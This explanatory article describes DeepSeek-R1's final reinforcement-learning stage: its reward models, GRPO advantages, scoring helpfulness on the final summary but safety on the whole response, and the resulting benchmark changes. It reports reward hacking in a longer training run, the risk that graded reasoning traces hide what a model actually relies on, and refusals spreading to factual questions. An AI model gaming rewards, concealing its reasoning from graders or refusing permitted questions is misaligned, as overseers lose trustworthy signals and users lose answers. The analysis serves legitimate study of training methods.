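# DeepSeek-R1's final reinforcement learning stage for helpfulness and harmlessness

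## Reasoning models, rewards and the training that came before

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a neural network that generates text piece by piece. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download R1 and run it. By September 2025, users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek has since released many successors, up to the V4 family (DeepSeek, 2026), but few companies have described their training as fully as DeepSeek did for R1. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls R1 the clearest documentation of how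 to train a reasoning model.

In the final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek aimed to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. The company scored helpfulness on the answer alone, but safety on both the answer and the reasoning. R1's users can read the reasoning, so harmful text there reaches them too. However, scoring the reasoning could teach a model to write reasoning that gets high scores but no longer reflects how it arrived at its answer.

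### The reasoning trace and the final summary

R1 first writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, between a pair of "think" tags. It then writes the answer, which DeepSeek calls the final summary.

Suppose someone asks how to get into a car with the keys locked inside. The reasoning trace might read, "The user is locked out. A wedge at the top of the door and a long rod would reach the lock button. But I can't tell whose car this is, so a locksmith is the better suggestion." The final summary might then be, "Call a locksmith or your roadside assistance, and have proof of ownership ready." A grader who reads only the final summary would see a cautious answer and miss the wedge-and-rod method, which appears only in the reasoning trace.

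### Imitation and reward

Training starts from a base model, which has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Such a model does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" continues with more questions about capitals. Developers use two main methods to turn a base model into an assistant.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate finished responses to prompts by predicting them token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses. A program or another model gives each response a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers have to decide how to score responses, but they don't need to write ideal ones in advance.

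Some of R1's training rewards were rule-based, meaning that a fixed check determined them. When R1 worked on a mathematics problem, it had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program compared that answer with the known one. A match received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. For programming problems, the check ran the code on test cases. Responses that kept the reasoning between the tags received a further reward. Rule-based rewards work only for tasks where a rule can judge the response. The revised version of the company's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

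No simple rule can tell whether a poem is any good or whether advice to a worried parent is sound. For such prompts developers use a reward model, a neural network that scores responses in place of a human judge. Typically it is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. It learns from preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The standard recipe turns the scores of two responses, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into a probability that a judge would prefer A:

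$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the network until the responses that the judges chose tend to score higher. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Developers can also label single responses as acceptable or not and train the network to predict the label. DeepSeek used pairs for helpfulness and single labels for safety.

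A reward model only approximates the judgement it replaces. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, the model in training may find responses that score well because of a flaw in the reward but are no better for the user, a problem known as reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of R1, gives reward hacking as a main reason for not using reward models for mathematics, code and logic, where the company relied on fixed checks.

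### How GRPO turns rewards into training

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company introduced in an earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The algorithm needs to compare each reward with the reward expected for that prompt, because a correct answer to a very hard question should be reinforced more strongly than a correct answer to an easy one. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, so it requires a lot of memory and computation.

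GRPO does without it. The model generates a group of responses to the same prompt, 16 of them in R1's case, and the group's own average serves as the standard. Each response then receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. If 4 of 16 responses to a mathematics problem are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one of the 16 were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87, because dividing by the standard deviation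 amplifies rare successes. If all 16 earn the same reward, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt.

Comparison within a group also suits reward models, as *DeepSeekMath* points out, since they too learn from comparisons between responses to one prompt.

Two other terms keep training stable. The first, clipping, limits how much an update can gain by making a response more or less likely than it was when the model generated it. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, an earlier copy that DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

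GRPO gives each R1 response a single advantage, which applies to every token regardless of which part of the text earned the reward. If a reward model scores only the final summary and gives it a high score, training also reinforces the reasoning trace that came before. Leaving the trace out of the grading therefore removes direct pressure on its wording, but training can still change it.

### From V3-Base to Dev3

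R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. As an experiment, DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards to this model without fine-tuning it beforehand, which produced R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, but they were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese.

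To train R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base, this time with a small fine-tuning set called the "cold-start" data. R1-Zero generated several reasoning traces for each of thousands of prompts, and DeepSeek kept the readable ones that reached the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of these traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using theirs as examples, and people checked the results.

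R1's habit of writing "I" in its reasoning traces is largely a style that DeepSeek chose. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the motive was mainly to make the product more appealing, since users find the reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person's first-person thoughts. The company concedes that this style may win unwarranted trust from users.

The final summaries came from this step too. R1-Zero had given little more than a bare answer after its trace, so DeepSeek had its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, write a proper solution from each trace. DeepSeek instructed V3 to stay faithful to the trace and add no new steps or conclusions, so the final summaries in these first examples did summarize the traces.

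Fine-tuning on this data produced a first intermediate version, Dev1. The first reinforcement learning stage then trained Dev1 on mathematics, code, science and logic to produce Dev2. DeepSeek added a language consistency reward to the rule-based rewards, equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that are in the target language. This reward slightly lowered performance in tests on a smaller model, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. DeepSeek was therefore already grading the visible reasoning before the final stage, but only for its language and tags.

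DeepSeek used Dev2 mainly to generate training examples. It had the model write several responses to each of a large set of reasoning prompts, then removed incorrect answers and messy reasoning traces, which left about 600,000 samples. Another 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, factual questions, translation and role-play. Many of these came from DeepSeek-V3's training data, and for some tasks V3 wrote a reasoning trace to go before the answer. Simple prompts such as "hello" got no trace. The full set held 804,745 samples, three quarters of them mathematics and code. DeepSeek then returned to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on this set to produce Dev3, the version that entered the final stage.

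### Why Dev3 was not yet the finished model

Dev3 was strong at mathematics but mediocre as an assistant. The scores below for the three intermediate versions come from Guo and colleagues, and the DeepSeek-V3 scores come from *DeepSeek-R1*. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard approximate user preferences by having a language model compare two answers to an open-ended request and pick the better one. DeepSeek showed the judging model only the final summaries.

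| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 70.0 | 85.5 |

The first reinforcement learning stage added 15 points on the mathematics contest, but the Arena-Hard score fell by almost 4. The stage rewarded correctness, format and language, but not clarity or consideration for the user. Fine-tuning on a broader dataset recovered some of the loss, but Dev3 still scored below V3, DeepSeek's chat model, on both preference tests, although its mathematics score was twice as high.

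The training up to this point also had a safety gap, since none of its rewards measured harm. A response with dangerous instructions in its reasoning trace could earn the full reward as long as the answer was correct and the tags were in place. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that better reasoning can also make a dangerous plan more workable once someone gets past a model's refusals. DeepSeek addressed both shortcomings with a second round of reinforcement learning, which kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and added the two reward models for everything else.

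### The published accounts

Three DeepSeek documents describe that final stage. The preprint came out with the model in January 2025 and covers the stage in a single paragraph. That paragraph already includes the central design choice, which was to judge helpfulness on the final summary and harmlessness on the entire response. It contains almost nothing about how DeepSeek built the reward models, except that the company drew on its methods for V3.

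Most of that detail comes from the second document, the *Nature* article of 17 September 2025, and its long supplement. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to have gone through peer review. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek responded to the referees by clarifying technical points, including the kinds of data it had trained on and the model's safety. The article gives the size of the two reward models' training sets, how DeepSeek labelled them, and the number of steps for which the preference rewards were used. The third document, a January 2026 revision of the preprint, has an appendix with material that the article includes only in its supplement, such as the prompt for judging preference pairs and an account of reward hacking during training.

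DeepSeek has released samples of its data but not the full training sets. Outsiders can freely test the finished R1, but they depend on the company's own description of what happened during the final stage.

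## How the final stage was built

DeepSeek trained Dev3 for another 1,700 steps to produce R1. For the first 1,300 steps, it used only reasoning problems and rule-based rewards, much as in the earlier reinforcement learning stage. It added the general prompts and the two reward models for the last 400. Guo and colleagues describe most of the procedure in the methods section of their article and the rest in its supplement, but the two descriptions are inconsistent in a few places.

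### The prompts

DeepSeek assembled five sets of prompts, all in Chinese or English.

| Set | Prompts | Expected output | Main source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation | Match with the known answer |
| Code | 17,000 | A working program | Test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | One of four to eight options | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number | Automatic check |
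| General | 66,000 | An open-ended response | One of the two reward models |

The mathematics problems come from contests ranging from regional competitions to international Olympiads. Almost half of the science questions are about chemistry, and most of the rest are about biology or physics. The logic set combines brain teasers from the web with puzzles that a program can check, including ciphers, arithmetic games and the Zebra puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and who owns the zebra.

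For code, DeepSeek used contest problems and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks collected from the code-sharing site GitHub. In each bug-fixing task, the model receives a faulty program and a description of the fault, and must repair the program so that it passes the tests. Guo and colleagues do not make clear whether the 17,000 includes these tasks.

The general set covers creative writing, editing, factual questions and role-play. The supplement is inconsistent about the set's size. Its text describes 66,000 questions for helpfulness and a further 12,000 for harmlessness, but its table gives 66,000 for both together. Harmlessness prompts therefore made up 15% or 18% of the general prompts, and 7% or 8% of the whole collection.

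### The helpful reward model

DeepSeek trained the helpful reward model on 66,000 preference pairs. There were also 66,000 general prompts, but DeepSeek does not say whether the two sets overlap. The pairs used only non-reasoning prompts, which came from public datasets or from users who had agreed to share their data.

DeepSeek-V3 judged the pairs, so the preferences that shaped R1's answers came from a language model. For each pair, DeepSeek gave V3 the prompt, both responses and instructions in the format of Arena-Hard, one of the two preference tests on which Dev3 had scored below V3. V3 had to write its own answer first, then compare both responses with it and correct any mistakes it found. Next it had to assess whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise. If the prompt was ambiguous, the instructions favored asking for clarification over guessing. V3 also had to check for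 creativity where the prompt called for it, and for missing important information. It then gave one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better".

DeepSeek used V3 to score each pair of responses four times and averaged the results. It randomized the order of the responses each time because a language model used as a judge may score whichever comes first more highly. It kept only pairs in which the average scores of the two responses differed by more than 1.

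DeepSeek does not give the scores it assigned to each verdict, but a natural scale would count "slightly better" as 1 and "significantly better" as 2. On that scale, four verdicts of "slightly better" for the same response average 1, and DeepSeek would drop the pair. Three such verdicts and one "significantly better" average 1.25, and DeepSeek would keep it. If the judge always called the first response significantly better, DeepSeek would keep a pair only when the two responses appeared in the same order all four times, which happens one time in eight.

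This filter removes noisy labels, but it also removes pairs of responses that are close in quality, so the helpful reward model was trained on few such pairs. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to rank 16 responses from the same model to the same prompt, and many of those are likely to be close in quality.

DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses across the dataset. Otherwise, if V3 tended to pick longer responses, the reward model could have learned to reward length itself.

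The reward model has the same architecture as R1, plus an output layer that produces the score. DeepSeek trained it for one pass over the pairs in batches of 256, or about 258 updates. Training texts were limited to 8,192 tokens, but DeepSeek set no limit when using the model to score responses.

Guo and colleagues write the helpful reward as a function of two responses:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{helpful}} = \text{RM}_{\text{helpful}}(\text{Response}_A, \text{Response}_B)$$

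GRPO, however, needs a separate score for each response, so the reward model probably learned from pairs and then scored final summaries one at a time, as reward models usually do.

### The safety reward model

For safety, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under the company's guidelines. The safety reward model learned to tell the two classes apart from single responses:

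$$\text{Reward}_{\text{safety}} = \text{RM}_{\text{safety}}(\text{Response})$$

DeepSeek does not print the training objective. The usual one turns the network's output $s$ into a probability that the response is safe,

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

and penalizes the network when it assigns a low probability to the correct label. The other settings matched those of the helpful reward model, so the larger dataset made for about 414 updates.

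Labeling each response as safe or unsafe suits harmlessness training better than comparing responses in pairs. If two responses to a request for a bomb recipe both contain the recipe, a judge comparing them must still choose one, and the reward model will be trained to prefer it. Labeling each response separately marks both as unsafe.

The supplement describes both reward models as trained on "ranked responses", which would mean that the safety data also contained comparisons. The methods section is probably correct, because it explicitly contrasts the safety model's single labels with the pairwise training used for helpfulness.

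### DeepSeek's reasons for the split

Guo and colleagues scored helpfulness on the final summary alone. They wanted the score to reflect how useful and relevant the response was to the user, and they wanted to interfere as little as possible with the underlying reasoning.

The judging instructions call for answers that are concise and relevant throughout. A good reasoning trace is often neither, because the model tries approaches that don't work, goes back over earlier steps and checks the same result twice. Applying those standards to the trace would have interfered with the model's reasoning by discouraging habits that earlier training had built up.

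Guo and colleagues say they scored harmlessness on the whole response to find and reduce any risks, biases or harmful content that might arise during generation. One reason they gave for not scoring the reasoning trace for helpfulness was that doing so might interfere with the reasoning, but they do not discuss whether scoring it for safety might do the same.

### How the rewards add up

DeepSeek writes the total reward for a batch as a sum of three terms:

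$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

The first two each include the format reward for keeping the reasoning between the tags:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{accuracy}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{general}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reward model}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

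The third is the language consistency reward from the earlier stage, the share of the trace's words that are in the target language.

No single response collects all of these. A mathematics problem has no reward model score, and a request for a poem has no known answer to match. DeepSeek also assigned every general prompt to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and only the corresponding reward model scored the responses to it. Apart from the format and language rewards, which applied everywhere, the rewards came to this:

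| Kind of prompt | Score for content | Text that received the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code, science, logic | Rule-based check | The answer |
| Helpfulness | Helpful reward model | The final summary |
| Safety | Safety reward model | The reasoning trace and the final summary |

The safety reward model therefore evaluated R1's reasoning only on safety prompts. Suppose a user asks for a short story about a burglar, and R1 works out in its reasoning trace how to defeat a particular lock but leaves the method out of the story. The helpful reward model scores only the story, so the trace loses no reward as long as it stays between its tags and in the right language. The same is true of a trace that includes hazardous detail on the way to the correct option in a chemistry question. If R1 learned to keep harmful material out of its traces on such prompts, it did so by generalizing from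 the safety prompts.

The assignment also left helpfulness unmeasured on the safety prompts, so a blunt refusal to someone in distress and a refusal that suggests where to find help could both count as safe. If the safety set contained harmless questions that sound dangerous, the model could have earned the full reward by refusing those too, unless DeepSeek's guidelines treated needless refusals as a fault.

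DeepSeek gave accuracy and format equal weight and added the language reward directly to the total. DeepSeek does not report the range of either reward model's scores, so readers cannot tell how much the language and format rewards mattered relative to those scores. Their influence would also have varied from group to group. For example, if the safety reward model gave all 16 responses in a group the same score and all had the right format, the language reward alone would determine which ones training reinforced.

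### The schedule

In each round of training, the model first wrote responses to a set of prompts. DeepSeek's software then ran the reward model and the reference model over those responses. A separate program matched answers, checked the format and executed code, and because running code takes time, the software scheduled this work alongside the other steps. The round ended with an update to the model. Each reward model was the same size as R1, and the software moved models out of the processors' memory during phases that didn't use them.

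DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 for this stage because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 1, the model picks each token with the probability it has assigned to it. At 0.7, it picks likelier tokens more often, so a token with twice the probability of another becomes about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

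Guo and colleagues do not state how many prompts each step of this stage used, but they write that it kept most of the first stage's settings. Each step in the first stage used 32 prompts, with 16 responses to each. If the final stage did the same, its last 400 steps could have used at most 400 × 32 = 12,800 prompts, less than a fifth of the 66,000 general prompts. The number of general prompts used was probably lower, since DeepSeek describes the training data as a mixture of reasoning and general prompts.

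The same inference gives a rough estimate of how many reasoning traces the safety reward model scored. If all 12,800 prompts were general ones and DeepSeek drew safety prompts in proportion to their share of the set, about 2,000 to 2,300 were safety prompts. With 16 responses to each, the safety reward model would have scored at most about 37,000 responses. DeepSeek may have drawn safety prompts more often, but does not report the mixture.

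In the first stage, the model generated 8,192 responses at a time, which DeepSeek divided randomly among 16 training steps. If the final stage followed the same schedule, its last 400 steps would have used 25 rounds of fresh responses. In the later steps of each round, the model trained on responses that a slightly older version of it had written.

Two other settings, if they also carried over from the first stage, left the model fairly free to change. The penalty for moving away from the reference model had a weight of only 0.001. The clipping limit was 10, so an update could keep reinforcing a token in a well-scored response until the token was 11 times as likely as when the model generated it. Guo and colleagues write that a lower limit would have stopped the model from learning from many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one risked instability.

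DeepSeek kept the preference rewards to 400 steps because longer training on them may lead to reward hacking.

### Four responses to an unsafe request

To see what difference scoring the reasoning trace makes, suppose a user asks how to make a poison and the model writes four responses instead of 16. In response A, the model considers why the request is dangerous, without giving details, and refuses. In response B, it works out the ingredients and quantities in its reasoning trace, then refuses in the final summary. In response C, it works out the same recipe and gives it to the user. In response D, it refuses without any reasoning.

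In this example, a safe text scores 1, an unsafe text scores 0, and all four responses receive the same format and language rewards. The table compares the method DeepSeek chose with scoring only the final summary.

| Response | Trace | Final summary | Score, whole response | Advantage | Score, summary only | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | Refusal | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | Harmful | Refusal | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
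| C | Harmful | Harmful answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| D | None | Refusal | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |

When the whole response counts, the mean score and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every response is one standard deviation above or below the mean. When only the final summary counts, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.43. Each of the three refusals then has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43, or about +0.58, and the harmful answer's advantage is −0.75 / 0.43, or about −1.73.

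Training on whole-response scores makes response B less likely. If only the summary were scored, training would make B more likely, including the recipe in its trace, and the model would learn that it may write out a recipe as long as it ends with a refusal.

Whole-response scores also have drawbacks. B and C receive the same advantage, although C gives the recipe in its answer and B refuses to. B's refusal becomes less likely along with the trace before it, because the single score does not distinguish the harmful part from the rest. D also scores as well as A. The safety reward gives the model no reason to think a dangerous request through if it can refuse without thinking, and an empty trace cannot contain anything harmful.

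The gap between summary-only and whole-response scoring widens as the model gets better at refusing. If every final summary in a full group of 16 were a refusal but four of the traces contained a recipe, summary-only scores would all be 1, so every advantage would be zero and the four harmful traces would go uncorrected. With whole-response scores, those four responses would each have an advantage of −1.73, and the other 12 would each have +0.58.

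Real reward models usually produce graded scores instead of a plain 0 or 1, so dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Suppose that all four responses are harmless and the safety reward model scores them 0.97, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97. The standard deviation is only 0.005, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The format and language rewards would reduce this effect somewhat, but even when every response in a group is safe, training can still push the model towards whatever the safety reward model scores slightly higher.

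### From one score to every token

In the table, each response has one advantage, and training applies it to the whole text. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty, response $i$ changes the model in proportion to

$$A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the response, $o_{i,<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, assigns to that token. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. The sum covers both the reasoning trace and the final summary, and the same $A_i$ multiplies every term. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps, points out that GRPO therefore has no explicit way to reward good steps or penalize bad ones.

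Suppose a response to a helpfulness prompt has a reasoning trace of 900 tokens and a final summary of 300. The helpful reward model scores only the summary. If the score is high, training reinforces all 1,200 tokens, including the 900 that the reward model was not given.

Rule-based rewards can reinforce bad reasoning. On a science question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time, and the reward for a lucky guess also reinforces the reasoning before it, however confused.

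Such accidents partly cancel out over many groups. If the model opens about half of its traces with "Okay" and this doesn't affect the final summaries, responses with the word will score above the group average about as often as below it, so training won't consistently encourage or discourage it. But if the model rereads the user's instructions in some traces and its summaries follow them better as a result, rereading will appear more often in high-scoring responses. Training will then make rereading more common, even though the reward model scores only the summaries.

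Rewarding only the final summary still shapes the reasoning, mainly by reinforcing reasoning that leads to better summaries. A reward for the whole response also directly affects how the reasoning is worded. If the safety reward model gives lower scores to some kind of sentence, the model gets a higher reward by leaving such sentences out of its reasoning, whether or not the final summary changes.

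Under that pressure, a model might stop working out how to make the poison, or it might keep relying on the same knowledge without writing it down. In either case, the trace contains nothing harmful and the model gets a high score.

### What DeepSeek has not disclosed

DeepSeek has not published the guidelines that separated safe from unsafe responses. The distinction matters for reasoning traces because a model deciding whether to help with a dangerous request may need to name the danger, for instance by noting that two household chemicals produce a toxic gas. Training would have discouraged R1 from spelling out its reasons for refusing if the guidelines counted such a sentence as unsafe, but not if they counted only usable instructions.

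DeepSeek has not identified the annotators either, or stated whether they were people. The list of contributions in *DeepSeek-R1* names Zhuoshu Li and Yu Wu as joint leaders of data labelling for the entire project, but it doesn't identify who labelled the safety data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company no points for disclosing where its new human-generated data came from, what instructions it gave the people who produced it, or how it paid and protected them. The report did award points for the company's account of the data it had generated with models.

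It is also unclear whether the 106,000 labelled responses contained reasoning traces. Guo and colleagues call them "model-generated" without naming the model. DeepSeek built its reward models on the methods and data it had used for V3, an ordinary chat model that answers without a separate trace. If the safety reward model was trained only on ordinary answers, it then had to judge traces full of doubts, hypotheticals and reversals, which its training data lacked. Length could have added to the difficulty, because the training texts stopped at 8,192 tokens while the first stage had allowed responses of up to 32,768. But most general responses were probably much shorter than either limit, since the general samples in Dev3's fine-tuning set averaged about 1,420 tokens.

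DeepSeek reports no accuracy figures for either reward model. In the poison example, the result depends on whether the safety reward model detects the recipe in response B's trace. If it doesn't, the four scores become 1, 1, 0 and 1, the same as under summary-only scoring. If the safety reward model was poor at evaluating traces, DeepSeek's split would have worked much less well in training than its description suggests.

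DeepSeek has not published an ablation of the split, which would compare R1 with an otherwise identical model trained with safety scored on the final summary alone, or helpfulness on the whole response. It did run such a comparison for the language consistency reward, on a smaller model. Comparing Dev3 with R1 can't isolate the effect of the split, because the final stage made many changes at once, including 1,300 further training steps on reasoning problems. Outsiders can't easily run the experiment, because DeepSeek's list of releases includes R1-Zero, R1 and several smaller models trained on R1's data, but not Dev3 or the two reward models.

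## What the stage changed, and why it was kept short

The final stage improved the model most on the two preference tests, where the previous version, Dev3, had scored below DeepSeek's chat model, DeepSeek-V3. Guo and colleagues report these scores for DeepSeek-V3 and for the versions before and after the stage.

| Test | What it measures | Dev3 | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | How often a judge prefers the answer, adjusted for length | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
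| Arena-Hard | How often a judge prefers the answer, on harder prompts | 75.6 | 92.3 | 85.5 |
| IF-Eval | Obeying instructions that a program can check | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 78.1 | 79.8 | 39.2 |
| Codeforces | Rating in programming contests | 1746 | 2029 | 1134 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 66.9 | 63.7 | 68.0 |

In both preference tests, the judge compares the model's answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, Dev3 in effect lost 38 of every 100 comparisons, and R1 lost 12. On Arena-Hard, the losses fell from 24 to 8.

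IF-Eval tests whether a model follows requirements such as a word limit or a set format. DeepSeek used the strict version, in which a response counts only if it meets every requirement in the prompt. R1 gained five points but remained behind V3.

The mathematics score on AIME 2024 rose by only 1.7 points. The test has 30 problems, so this is about half a problem more, averaged over the 64 attempts DeepSeek sampled per problem.

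For Codeforces, a competitive programming site, DeepSeek gave the model problems from ten contests and worked out the rating that a human with the same results would have. These ratings work much like chess ratings, where a player who is 283 points ahead of another can expect to win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-283/400}} \approx 0.84$$

The improvement was much smaller on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems. R1 solved 83.5% of the medium problems, up from 81.4%, and 34.4% of the hard ones, up from 33.2%. Both versions solved all the easy ones.

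### Which rewards produced the gains

The table compares the model before and after all 1,700 steps, but the first 1,300 used no preference rewards. DeepSeek has not published scores from step 1,300, which would show how much the last 400 steps added, or an ablation that ran those 400 steps without the reward models.

The preference rewards, together with the general prompts introduced with them, probably produced most of both gains, 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. The evidence for this is indirect. The earlier reinforcement learning stage, which also relied on rule-based rewards, raised the AlpacaEval score by 5.7 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 3.8. If another 1,300 steps of the same kind of training had a similar effect, they would account for little of the AlpacaEval gain and none of the Arena-Hard gain. R1-Zero, which had only rule-based rewards and no fine-tuning,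 nearly matched R1 on AIME but scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval and 53.6 on Arena-Hard.

The Codeforces gain more likely came from the first 1,300 steps, which trained the model on programming problems. DeepSeek's experiment with the helpful reward model, described below, suggests that the preference rewards would have lowered this score.

The IF-Eval gain is harder to attribute. *DeepSeek-R1* links the result to instruction-following data in both the last round of fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning after it. Dev3 had already been through that fine-tuning, so the final five points came from reinforcement learning. They could reflect the general prompts, but DeepSeek does not break the gain down.

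### How closely the tests resembled the training

R1's helpfulness training was unusually close to the test DeepSeek then used to measure its helpfulness. V3 judged the preference pairs using instructions in the Arena-Hard format, so the helpful reward model learned what a judge tends to prefer under those instructions. In the evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judged R1's answers using the Arena-Hard procedure. In both training and evaluation, only the final summary was judged.

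DeepSeek hid the reasoning trace from the evaluation judge to avoid length bias, since a judge may favor longer text. This was reasonable, but it means neither preference score measures the quality or safety of the trace, so a version of R1 with an unreadable trace and the same final summaries would have scored just as well.

The two judges may also have favored similar kinds of answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not sought them out. A judge built on that data might favor the same kinds of answers as GPT-4 Turbo.

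There is still evidence that the gain was real. DeepSeek removed training passages that shared a run of ten words with a test question, though it concedes that paraphrased questions could get through. R1 also gained more on AlpacaEval, which has its own judging instructions and corrects for length, than on Arena-Hard. So the improvement wasn't confined to the format that the reward model had learned from.

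There is also some evidence from human voters on Chatbot Arena, where visitors submit a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in the ranking that adjusts for style, including length and formatting. The votes show that people liked the finished model, but because Dev3 was never included, there is no way to tell from them how much the final stage contributed.

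### Refusals on Chinese SimpleQA

R1 did worse than Dev3 on Chinese SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts. V3 also scored higher than R1, and the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* attributes that gap mainly to safety training. According to DeepSeek, R1 had become inclined to refuse certain questions, and its accuracy could have exceeded 70% without the safety training.

The stage-by-stage scores that DeepSeek published later support part of this. The score fell during the stage that introduced the safety reward model. But neither Dev3, which had not yet been through that stage, nor R1-Zero, which had no safety training, reached 70%. They scored 66.9% and 66.4%. DeepSeek may have meant an unpublished version that went through the final stage without the safety rewards, or accuracy on only the questions that R1 was willing to answer.

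Under either reading, a modest number of refusals would be enough to explain the drop from Dev3's 66.9% to R1's 63.7%. If R1 knew as much as Dev3 and declined questions at random, it would have had to decline about 5% of them. If it correctly answered 70% of the questions it attempted, it must have declined about 9%. DeepSeek has not published the refusal rate, which would settle the matter.

Scores on the English version of the test fit the refusal explanation. R1 scored 30.1% on that version, almost the same as R1-Zero's 30.3%, but trailed R1-Zero by 2.7 points on the Chinese version. A general loss of factual knowledge would probably have shown up in both languages. Refusals could affect the Chinese test more if it has more questions on subjects that are sensitive under DeepSeek's guidelines, but the company does not say which questions R1 declined.

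The results sections of the *Nature* supplement and the revised preprint still report the score of 63.7 but omit the explanation, and DeepSeek gives no reason for the omission. The original explanation, that refusing spread from safety prompts to ordinary factual questions, remains plausible given how the rewards worked. On a safety prompt, a refusal could earn full marks, and no helpfulness score counted against it.

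### The reward hacking experiment

DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to 400 steps after the model got worse at coding in a longer run. Guo and colleagues plot about 700 steps of training with the helpful reward model. The reward rises, but the share of Codeforces problems the model solves on a single attempt falls. The axis for that share runs only from 28% to 36%, so the loss was at most about eight percentage points.

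DeepSeek's explanation is that the reward model had systematic biases, and the model in training learned to produce responses those biases favored. V3's record as a judge makes such biases likely. RewardBench tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses when the right choice is already known. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 chose correctly 87.0% of the time on average, slightly more often than the best version of GPT-4o that DeepSeek tested, and 79.8% of the time in a category of deliberately difficult chat comparisons.

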